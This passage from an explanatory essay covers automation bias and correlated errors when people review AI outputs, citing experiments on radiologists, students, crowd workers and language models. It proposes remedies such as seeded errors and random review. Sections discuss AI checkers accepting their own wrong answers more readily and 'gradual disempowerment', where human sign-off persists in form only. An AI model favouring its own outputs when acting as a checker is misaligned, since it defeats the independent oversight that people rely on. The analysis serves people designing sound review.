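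Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without an AI system's probabilities. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them, measured against the combined opinion of five senior specialists. Yet seeing its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses became more accurate when the predictions were confident and less accurate when the predictions were uncertain.

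Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading although both were based largely on the same image.

Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a shadow on the X-ray raises it to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If the AI reports the same odds because of the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing new and should stay at 80%. If she treated the AI's report as independent evidence, she would multiply the two odds and get 16 to 1, or 94%. If she discounted the AI's odds to 2 to 1, she would still get 8 to 1, or 89%. She would then be overconfident even though she gave the AI less weight than independent evidence deserves.

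### The case for following the better tool

If a tool is usually right when it and the reviewer disagree, overriding it leads to more errors than accepting its answer. Suppose a tool is right on 95% of 2,000 files and a reviewer is right on 85%, with two possible answers for each file. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree on 370 files, and the tool will be right on 285 of those. A reviewer who always overrides the tool would make 200 more errors than one who always accepts its answer.

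Statistical tools had an advantage over people long before today's AI. Dietvorst and colleagues cite an analysis of 136 studies of human health and behavior, in which algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average.

Medical evidence suggests that professionals can gain little from a tool that outperforms them. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. That model is now several generations old, so current ones might have a larger lead. However, the trial used only six written cases and did not measure why the physicians gained so little.

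Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's prediction with their own reading properly, most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. An audit firm that applied this would let a reliable tool match routine invoices by itself and give contracts with unusual terms to an auditor.

Combining people and AI can still work well. In a Swedish screening trial with almost 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more in such tasks because a radiologist can check a marked spot quickly, whereas checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation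 directly, but if it is right, tools that point an auditor to a clause should help more than tools that give her a conclusion.

### What average accuracy leaves out

A tool can be more accurate than a reviewer on average and still be useless on the cases that matter most. Suppose 100 of 10,000 tax returns use a new evasion scheme that was not in the tool's training data. The tool passes all 100 but is right on 98% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 97%. An examiner catches 70 of the 100 but is right on only 92% of the rest, so her overall accuracy is about 92%. An office that relied on these averages would tell her to defer to the tool, and all 100 returns would get through.

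Real tools have had such blind spots. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that selected American patients for extra care, using past spending as a stand-in for illness. Because less money goes to Black patients who are equally ill, the algorithm selected too few of them, although it did what it was trained to do. In a simulation, using a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

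Reviewers would not necessarily catch such errors by overriding the tool more often. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model designed to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers later tested it independently, it missed two thirds of cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The clinicians who used it saw one patient at a time and had not recognised how poorly it performed. An office needs to know the tool's error rate for each kind of case before it can tell reviewers when to defer to it.

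Splitting the work by the tool's confidence, as Agarwal and colleagues propose, would not solve the problem if the tool gives a wrong answer with high confidence. It would classify returns that use the new scheme as ordinary, so they would never reach an examiner.

Relying on the tool for routine cases could also weaken the skills that reviewers need for the rest. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. They found at least one such growth in 28.4% of the examinations they did without AI before their clinics introduced an AI detector, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and nobody has shown that the decline lasted. If the decline is real, though, even experienced reviewers can lose skill by using the tool.

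## How one AI error can pass many reviewers

Several people usually review an important file. At an audit firm, a manager checks the auditor's work, and a partner checks the manager's. Each extra reviewer should catch some errors that earlier ones missed, but will catch far fewer if everyone starts from the same AI output. Adding a second AI system doesn't fully solve this, because different language models often make the same mistakes.

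### Three reviewers and one tool

Take the earlier example of a lease whose length an AI tool gets wrong. If each of n reviewers catches the error independently with probability c, the chance that all of them miss it is

(1 − c)^n

With c = 0.6, a single reviewer misses 40% of such errors, but all three reviewers miss only 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose that in a share q of cases the tool's answer is so convincing that all the reviewers defer to it. In the remaining cases they work independently, as before. The chance that the error gets through becomes

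q + (1 − q)(1 − c)^n

If q is 0.5, three reviewers let through 53.2% of errors. The table shows other values, again with c = 0.6. All these numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured q for auditors or examiners.

| Share of cases in which all defer (q) | One reviewer | Three reviewers | Five reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 6.4% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 46% | 15.8% | 10.9% |
| 0.25 | 55% | 29.8% | 25.8% |
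| 0.5 | 70% | 53.2% | 50.5% |

When q is 0.5, going from three reviewers to five barely lowers the figure, and no number of reviewers could bring it below 50%. Halving q would lower it much more.

Correlated errors are errors that several reviewers make on the same case because they share a tool or a source. A firm that tests its reviewers one at a time won't notice them. With q at 0.5, each reviewer catches 30% of errors (0.5 × 0.6), so a manager who assumed independence would expect 34.3% to get past all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The firm would find the true figure, 53.2%, only by giving all three reviewers the same seeded errors and counting how often all three missed the same one.

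People make some of the same errors even when they don't share a tool. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. Some were dermatologists or endoscopists, but many of the tasks, such as spotting faked videos, did not require professional training. When an AI system was wrong and one person working without it was right, a second person who had not seen the system's answer gave the same wrong answer as the system 53% of the time. Cases that mislead the AI system are evidently often hard for people too.

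### Two students at one screen

In the second of the flight experiments described earlier, Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. The pilot in each pair handled the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while working through 75 multiplication problems. Both knew they were responsible for monitoring.

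In an experiment with 48 pairs of students and 48 students working alone, having a second person made no significant difference to omission errors or commission errors. The students missed an average of 31% of the events that the aid did not announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, a pair would miss about 10%. The experiment would probably have detected such a large improvement, so the two students in a pair were almost certainly not independent checks.

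One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites research in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Another possible reason is that the co-pilots also had sums to do, although a busy audit manager has other work too. A parallel NASA study found automation bias among professional pilots in two-person crews, but no pilots in the study flew alone, so it can't show whether the second pilot helped.

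An audit partner might be more independent than a co-pilot because she checks the file later, in a different room, and has the authority to send it back. But she also sees that a colleague has approved the tool's answer, which gives her two reasons to accept it. No published experiment appears to have passed the same wrong AI output along a chain of working reviewers.

### One ranking for everyone

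Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, so they can all fail together when conditions change. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that monoculture can also do harm under normal conditions, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces.

In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm. The firms choose in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available. If both use the algorithm, the second firm has to take the next name on the same list. If it made its own ranking instead, its first choice would often still be available, and an independent first choice is better on average than the second name on a shared list.

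Under fairly general conditions, there is always an algorithm that ranks candidates more accurately than two hiring firms do themselves, but leaves both with worse hires than if neither had used it. Each firm would still do better to adopt it, whatever the other does. A perfect algorithm would give the best hires, so sharing an algorithm isn't always harmful. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) analyses a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

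Two offices that choose firms to inspect have a problem similar to that of the employers in the theorem, although the theorem doesn't apply directly because reviewers don't compete for files as employers compete for candidates. If both offices use the same ranking and it places a dishonest firm near the bottom, neither inspects that firm. If the second office used a separate ranking, the firm might be near the top of it.

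### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying different AI systems could keep offices from all repeating the same error, but only if those systems made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

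Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the employers had chosen independently, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews (0.75 multiplied by itself 20 times). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. A patent application or tax return that passes through 20 offices with different AI tools might likewise get much less scrutiny than it would from 20 independent reviews.

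Good models agree often just because they are usually right, so a fair measure has to subtract the agreement expected by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models agree here when both are right or both are wrong. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% of questions by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 91%, their error consistency is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model gives. Across 130 models, they found that mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

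*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) converts the overlap into a number of independent opinions. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent votes. The nine AI judges in the study had an average correlation of 0.391, so together they were worth only 2.18 votes. By the same formula, a panel of any size with that correlation would be worth less than 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on almost none.

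A majority vote among AI models can do worse than a single good model when the models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but when models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

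Some of the figures exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models on 568 yes-or-no questions. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. By that definition, two forecasters who always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even though nothing had misled either of them.

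Newer models can also make substantially different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) used three leading models from different companies to check whether AI-generated work met set criteria. Their errors overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on programming tasks. Some models were too strict and others too lenient, a difference that a multiple-choice test would not reveal. None of these studies used audit files or tax returns, so the overlap could be higher or lower on the material that reviewers check.

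### An AI system as the second checker

A firm that uses a second AI system to check the first before a person sees the result should at least use a different model for the check. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked wrong answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had produced them. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. A model that accepted 40% of other models' wrong answers, for example, would accept between 61% and 85% of its own.

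In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), using a different model as a reviewer helped find more of the 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7%. But two reviews by the other company's model did not find significantly fewer errors than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from that model's greater skill rather than its independence. Song also could not verify many of the records for the same-model reviews.

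Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, found less benefit. In their system, AI models proposed evidence for and against 300 factual claims, and another model audited each proposal. The verdicts that survived the audit were right 77% to 81% of the time. Using a larger auditing model, or one from another family, did not make these verdicts more reliable or more independent of the verdicts of a separate AI judge.

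An AI checker can also inherit errors from the tool it is checking. *Trusting the Tool* tested language models that searched computer code for security flaws using notes from an analysis program. When a note falsely listed a necessary safeguard as present, the models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws than with true notes about the same code. Notes that falsely listed a safeguard as missing never significantly reduced accuracy, and the models often looked for the safeguard and found it. If an AI checker treats leases the same way, a tool's false report that no lease can end early is more dangerous than a false warning that one can.

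Showing a person several AI opinions seems to help only a little. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people who saw advice from three AI systems were correct about 74% of the time on a task about income, compared with 71% for those who saw advice from one. They also did slightly better on a dating task, but not on one about reoffending. Advice from five systems was not significantly better than advice from one on any of the tasks, none of which resembled an audit.

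### The same error in 80 audits

Suppose an audit firm's tool reads 10,000 leases for 80 clients and gets 100 of them wrong, always because it ignores a late amendment. Each audit team has one or two of the misread leases. If the teams correct 30 of the errors, each error looks isolated to the team that corrects it. Only somebody who collected all 30 would see that they have the same cause. The pattern in the Dutch benefits model's selections was just as hard to see from single files.

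The 70 uncorrected errors now have an auditor's approval. If the firm uses approved files to train the next version of the tool, that version may also learn to ignore amendments. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) describes such loops, in which decisions alter the data used to train or test later models. The loop disappears if the new data don't depend on those decisions, for instance if experts reread some leases without seeing the tool's answers.

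The approved files can also mislead the firm when it compares tools. The old tool agrees with the approved record on 9,970 leases: the 9,900 it read correctly and the 70 it misread that reviewers missed. A perfect tool would agree on only 9,930, because the record is wrong on those 70. The firm would score the old tool at 99.7% and the perfect one at 99.3%, and might reject the better tool. The old tool scores higher than a perfect one whenever reviewers catch fewer than half of the old tool's errors.

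In *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), retraining models on a mixture of human labels and the models' own labels made them more accurate but also more biased. A firm that monitored only average accuracy would take that for an improvement. No reviewers corrected the models' labels in these experiments, though, and human correction could weaken this feedback effect. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) found that domain experts who labelled text with automated suggestions stayed appropriately sceptical, and predicted that the suggestions were unlikely to cause significant bias. But the experts also took less initiative, so they might still omit labels that the tool failed to suggest.

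### What people under review can learn

A tax adviser who files 300 similar returns sees the outcome of each one, but an examiner who wrongly clears a return does not learn of the mistake. Suppose the adviser tries several descriptions of a doubtful deduction and notices that one never leads to a query. She can then use that description for all 300 clients. If independent examiners each let the deduction through 40% of the time, about 120 of the returns would pass. If one tool screens all the returns without flagging that description, and examiners look only at what it flags, all 300 would pass.

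This can happen without any intent to defraud, because advisers may just copy the wording that caused the least trouble last year. Patent applicants can already make prior art harder to find through their choice of words. It is still conjecture that people under review will systematically exploit what a shared tool misses, although they have an obvious incentive. The advantage would also disappear once the tool could recognise the deduction, because all 300 returns would then fail. Random checks would make such a weakness riskier to rely on.

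### When human checks remain only in form

Some writers on AI safety worry that influence could gradually pass to AI systems while people keep their titles and still sign off on the work, which is sometimes called gradual disempowerment. This could happen without anyone deciding on it and without the AI systems having hostile aims. An audit firm might cut staff because its tool is usually right. The remaining auditors would have less time to look for errors and less practice at finding them, so they would override the tool less often. The firm could then take the rarity of overrides as evidence that the tool needs even less checking. In the formula for layered review, q would approach 1, and the error would pass however many people sign the file and however skilled they are.

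The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that automation bias discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves, which can weaken their ability to act independently. It adds that the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. Goel and colleagues worry that as models' errors become harder for people to find, people will rely more on other AI systems to find them, while the models' errors also become more alike.

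Only parts of this chain have been studied in professional reviewers. Radiologists and teachers have accepted wrong outputs in experiments, and endoscopists may have lost some skill after their clinics adopted AI. The finding that a second person adds little comes from research on students. The evidence on shared mistakes comes from tests of AI models, and the evidence on retraining comes mostly from experiments without reviewers. The claim that institutions will lose real control while keeping their formal checks is conjecture.

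Spiro looked for AI influence on a whole group of people, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus, and found none. After ChatGPT became available, their forecasts moved in the direction of language models' errors, but no more than their movement towards the correct answer would explain. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. These forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them.

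### Fixing the error once

Shared errors are easier to correct than scattered human ones. If one tool misreads 100 leases because it ignores amendments, a single correction prevents all future errors of that kind, and the firm can run the corrected tool on its old files to find the 70 errors that its auditors missed. If 100 auditors had misread leases for 100 different reasons, the firm would have to find and correct each mistake separately.

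A shared error also has more chances of being discovered than a mistake that only one person makes. Suppose the auditor of each of the 100 misread leases has a 2% chance of noticing the mistake and reporting it as a fault in the tool. If the auditors work independently, the chance of at least one report is about 87% (1 − 0.98^100). But if deference to the tool lowers the chance per lease to 0.02%, the chance of at least one report falls to about 2%.

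A report of an error also has to reach somebody who believes it. In its accounting scandal, the Post Office treated hundreds of cases as separate thefts when they had the same cause. Even when an office identifies a fault, correcting the software doesn't undo past decisions. A tax office may no longer be able to reopen an old return, and a competitor may already have paid for a licence on a patent that the examiner should have refused.

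## Ways of keeping the reviewer's check independent

An employer can make reviewers more accountable, give them more time, or change what they see, when they see it and which files they reopen. No published experiment appears to show that any of the measures below makes working auditors, examiners or inspectors accept fewer wrong AI outputs. The table lists who has tried each measure.

| Measure | Auditors, examiners and inspectors | Other people |
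|---|---|---|
| Judging first | No known test | Online workers, members of the public |
| Warnings | No known test | Students, members of the public |
| AI training | No known test | Physicians |
| Explanations | Audit managers, with sound estimates only | Crowd workers, tutors |
| Seeded errors in live work | In use with airport baggage screeners | Volunteers in related search experiments |
| Random review | In use with tax examiners, to estimate misreporting | – |

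### Judging before seeing the output

A reviewer can record an answer before seeing the AI output, then revise that answer afterwards. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach with 199 online workers, along with two other designs meant to make people think before accepting a suggestion. In one, participants had to click a button to see the suggestion, and in the other they had to wait 30 seconds for it.

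Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the questions. The table combines the three designs, whose results did not differ reliably.

| | Suggestion shown at once | Three designs combined | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | 64% | 48% | – |
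| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The designs recovered less than half of the accuracy that participants lost to wrong suggestions. Total accuracy barely changed, which suggests that participants also rejected more correct suggestions. Participants rated the designs as more complex. Those who enjoy mental effort benefited more.

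*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people change their first answer after seeing the AI's. In the first experiment, 150 members of the public in Spain read testimonies from three criminal cases and rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimonies.

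Of the people who judged that case before seeing the AI assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who saw the assessment first. But once the first group had seen the assessment and could confirm or change their answer, only 43% were right, compared with 34% of the other group at the same step, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, while 67 chose "medium". An auditor might similarly write a vague query when the evidence calls for a correction.

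A firm could keep the reviewer's first answer on record and send any disagreement with the AI tool to a colleague who has not seen its output. Otherwise, the reviewer may abandon a correct judgment when the tool contradicts it.

Judging first doesn't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this general kind failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on psychiatric violence-risk decisions. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such designs may have worsened automation bias.

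Judging each item before seeing the tool's answer also uses up much of the time the tool was supposed to save. If reading a lease takes 15 minutes, reading all 200 before opening the tool's entries takes 50 hours. Reading a random 20 first takes five hours and would show the firm how often its auditors switch from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the tool's entry, but the tool could still sway their judgment on the other 180.

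### Warnings about AI errors

Warning reviewers that an AI tool can make mistakes takes very little effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings in a simulated medical task. Participants decided whether tissue samples showed a disease by judging which of two colours was more common. The AI system gave wrong advice on 10 of the 60 samples, always those with the same mix of colours.

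The first experiment had 175 students. Those who read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong made errors on 13% of the samples with wrong advice. The error rate was 20% among students who read that 80% of the recommendations were correct, and 29% among those who read neither statement. Only the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the group that read neither statement was reliable, and only in the second half of the task, so the experiment doesn't establish that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct".

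The other two experiments used online participants and a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. In the second experiment, with 198 people, the error rate on the samples with wrong advice was about 17% with the warning and 30% without it. The third, with 243 people, added a group that worked without AI.

| Third experiment | While the AI was on | After it was switched off |
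|---|---|---|
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The warning made no reliable difference while participants were using the AI, and people with AI made many more errors than people without it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning helped later, when participants worked alone, because only the unwarned group did reliably worse than the group that had never used AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ reliably, so this is weak evidence of a lasting benefit.

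Warnings have limited effect, perhaps because a reviewer who knows how often a tool fails still doesn't know which outputs are wrong. In the first experiment, students who received no information estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, yet they made the most errors.

### Training in AI

A longer course can teach reviewers how a language model works and how to question what it produces. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) studied 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of such training. The physicians worked through six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases.

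Physicians who received the planted errors averaged 73.3% on their diagnoses, compared with 84.9% for those who did not. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference on the three with errors was about 28 points.

The training did not make these physicians immune to wrong suggestions. It may still have helped, but the trial could not show this because it had no untrained group for comparison. An audit firm could test whether training helps its auditors by training half of them first, then giving everyone the same seeded errors before the rest take the course. A 20-hour course for 500 auditors would take 10,000 working hours, so a firm has good reason to test it.

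### Explanations and evidence

An explanation can help a reviewer check an AI output, but it can also seem so complete that the reviewer doesn't check. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers assessed eight factual claims, each shown with an AI system's verdict. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants could use the verdict or decide the claim needed more research.

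Some people saw written reasons for the system's verdict, some saw reasons for its uncertainty, and others saw only the verdict and the system's certainty as a percentage. Everyone could open the two documents the verdict was based on, on the same screen.

| | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts used | 39% | 32% | 36% |
| Opened all the documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

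The differences in the first row could be due to chance. Explanations made people read less of the evidence, but they did not reliably change how many wrong verdicts people used. Because every group had the documents, the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself helped.

Putting the documents on the same screen may have encouraged people to open them. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10–28% of people clicked links to outside sources. An audit tool could likewise show the relevant page of a lease beside each entry.

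A tool that chooses the evidence for its own answer can omit the same thing from both. If it misses an amendment on page 41 to a term on page 3, it will show the auditor only page 3, which supports the wrong answer. A separate search for every amendment would be a more independent check than reading the page the tool chose, even if the tool's explanation is clear and its quotation accurate.

Professional knowledge doesn't prevent overreliance on AI. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and the public 76%. When it also gave written reasons, the two groups no longer differed reliably. On questions where the AI's suggestion was wrong, both groups did better without it.

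Breaking an output into steps can make it easier to check. For the length of a lease, the steps could be the original length, each amendment, whether both parties signed that amendment, and the final length. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that breaking advice into steps could help on difficult tasks when the advice was misleading, particularly if people considered each step explicitly. But it took more mental effort, and people who made a mistake at one step sometimes went on to reject good advice.

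The experiment in which audit managers read a longer memo doesn't show whether explanations help auditors catch mistakes, because the AI estimate had no planted mistake.

### Seeded errors in live work

Airports test baggage screeners with fake threats during ordinary shifts, a method called threat image projection. Software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the scan of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, a message shows that the threat was fake, and she checks the real bag. If she clears the bag, a message shows what she missed. The airport can then calculate how many fake threats each screener catches.

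Threat image projection also makes threats less rare and gives screeners feedback they almost never get from real bombs. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that short periods with frequent targets and full feedback helped volunteers keep finding targets when targets became rare again. This supports the idea behind the method, but the volunteers were not checking AI outputs.

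An audit firm could change the lease term in one of the tool's entries from six years to ten and see whether the auditor approves or corrects it. The software would then reveal the change and restore the original entry. It would have to keep a separate list of planted errors and block the final sign-off until it had removed them all, because a forgotten one could end up in a client's accounts.

That test would measure commission errors. To measure omission errors, a patent office could remove a document it knows to be decisive from an AI search list, see whether the examiner finds it another way, and restore it before the examiner makes a final decision. The office would need to know about the document already, perhaps from another country's search report, so this test would be harder to run on every kind of application.

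Leigh Coney, a consultant quoted in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, recommends planting errors in banks' AI outputs and sharing anonymized results with the whole team. He does not appear to have tested this advice. Anonymity could make reviewers less likely to see the exercise as a trap, though managers would still need individual results to find out who needs help.

Suppose an audit firm plants 100 errors in its AI tool's output and its auditors accept 35. The acceptance rate is 35%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 45% if the decisions are independent. The firm should copy mistakes the tool has actually made, so that the planted errors are not too easy to spot. Each planted error also takes up time a reviewer could have spent on a real error.

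### Random review of files the tool did not flag

An office can estimate how many real problems the tool has left unflagged by drawing unflagged files at random and examining them fully, much as the IRS does with a random sample of tax returns. Seeded errors measure only how well reviewers catch known mistakes.

Suppose a tool flags 1,000 of 21,000 files and reviewers find problems in 300 of them. The office then draws 400 of the 20,000 unflagged files at random and finds problems in 4:

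estimated rate = 4 / 400 = 1%

That suggests about 200 of the unflagged files have problems, so the tool may have missed 40% of all the files with problems (200 out of 500). But four is a small number, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 2.5%, or roughly 55 to 510 files. The share missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 63%.

A larger sample would narrow the range. With 16 problems in 1,600 files, the estimate would still be 1%, but the interval would run from about 0.6% to 1.6%. Finding no problems in 400 files would not prove that the rest had none. A rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the sample size, so the rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, or 150 files.

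The calculation is correct only if reviewers find every problem in the sample. If they find only 80%, the best estimate rises from 1% to 1.25%. The office should also mix these files with flagged ones and not tell reviewers which are which, so that they read both equally carefully.

At two hours per file, the review of 400 files would take 800 hours, or 200 hours for each problem found. From it, the office also learns whether it can safely leave the other 19,600 files unopened, which would take 39,200 hours to review in full. A manager who judged the review only by the number of problems found would probably cancel it and lose that information.

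### The duty in EU law

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing them must be able to remain aware of their possible tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The UK audit regulator's guidance also names this bias.

The EU duty does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The act's list of high-risk uses includes decisions about eligibility for public benefits, so the act would probably cover a system like the Dutch childcare model. The list does not include financial audits or patent searches.

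A provider could meet a requirement for awareness by putting a warning on the screen, but the students in the first warning experiment knew roughly how often the AI was wrong and still followed it. Vicente and Matute point out that current legislation doesn't define adequate human supervision. A regulator could ask for results from seeded errors and random reviews, which would show whether people catch the system's mistakes.
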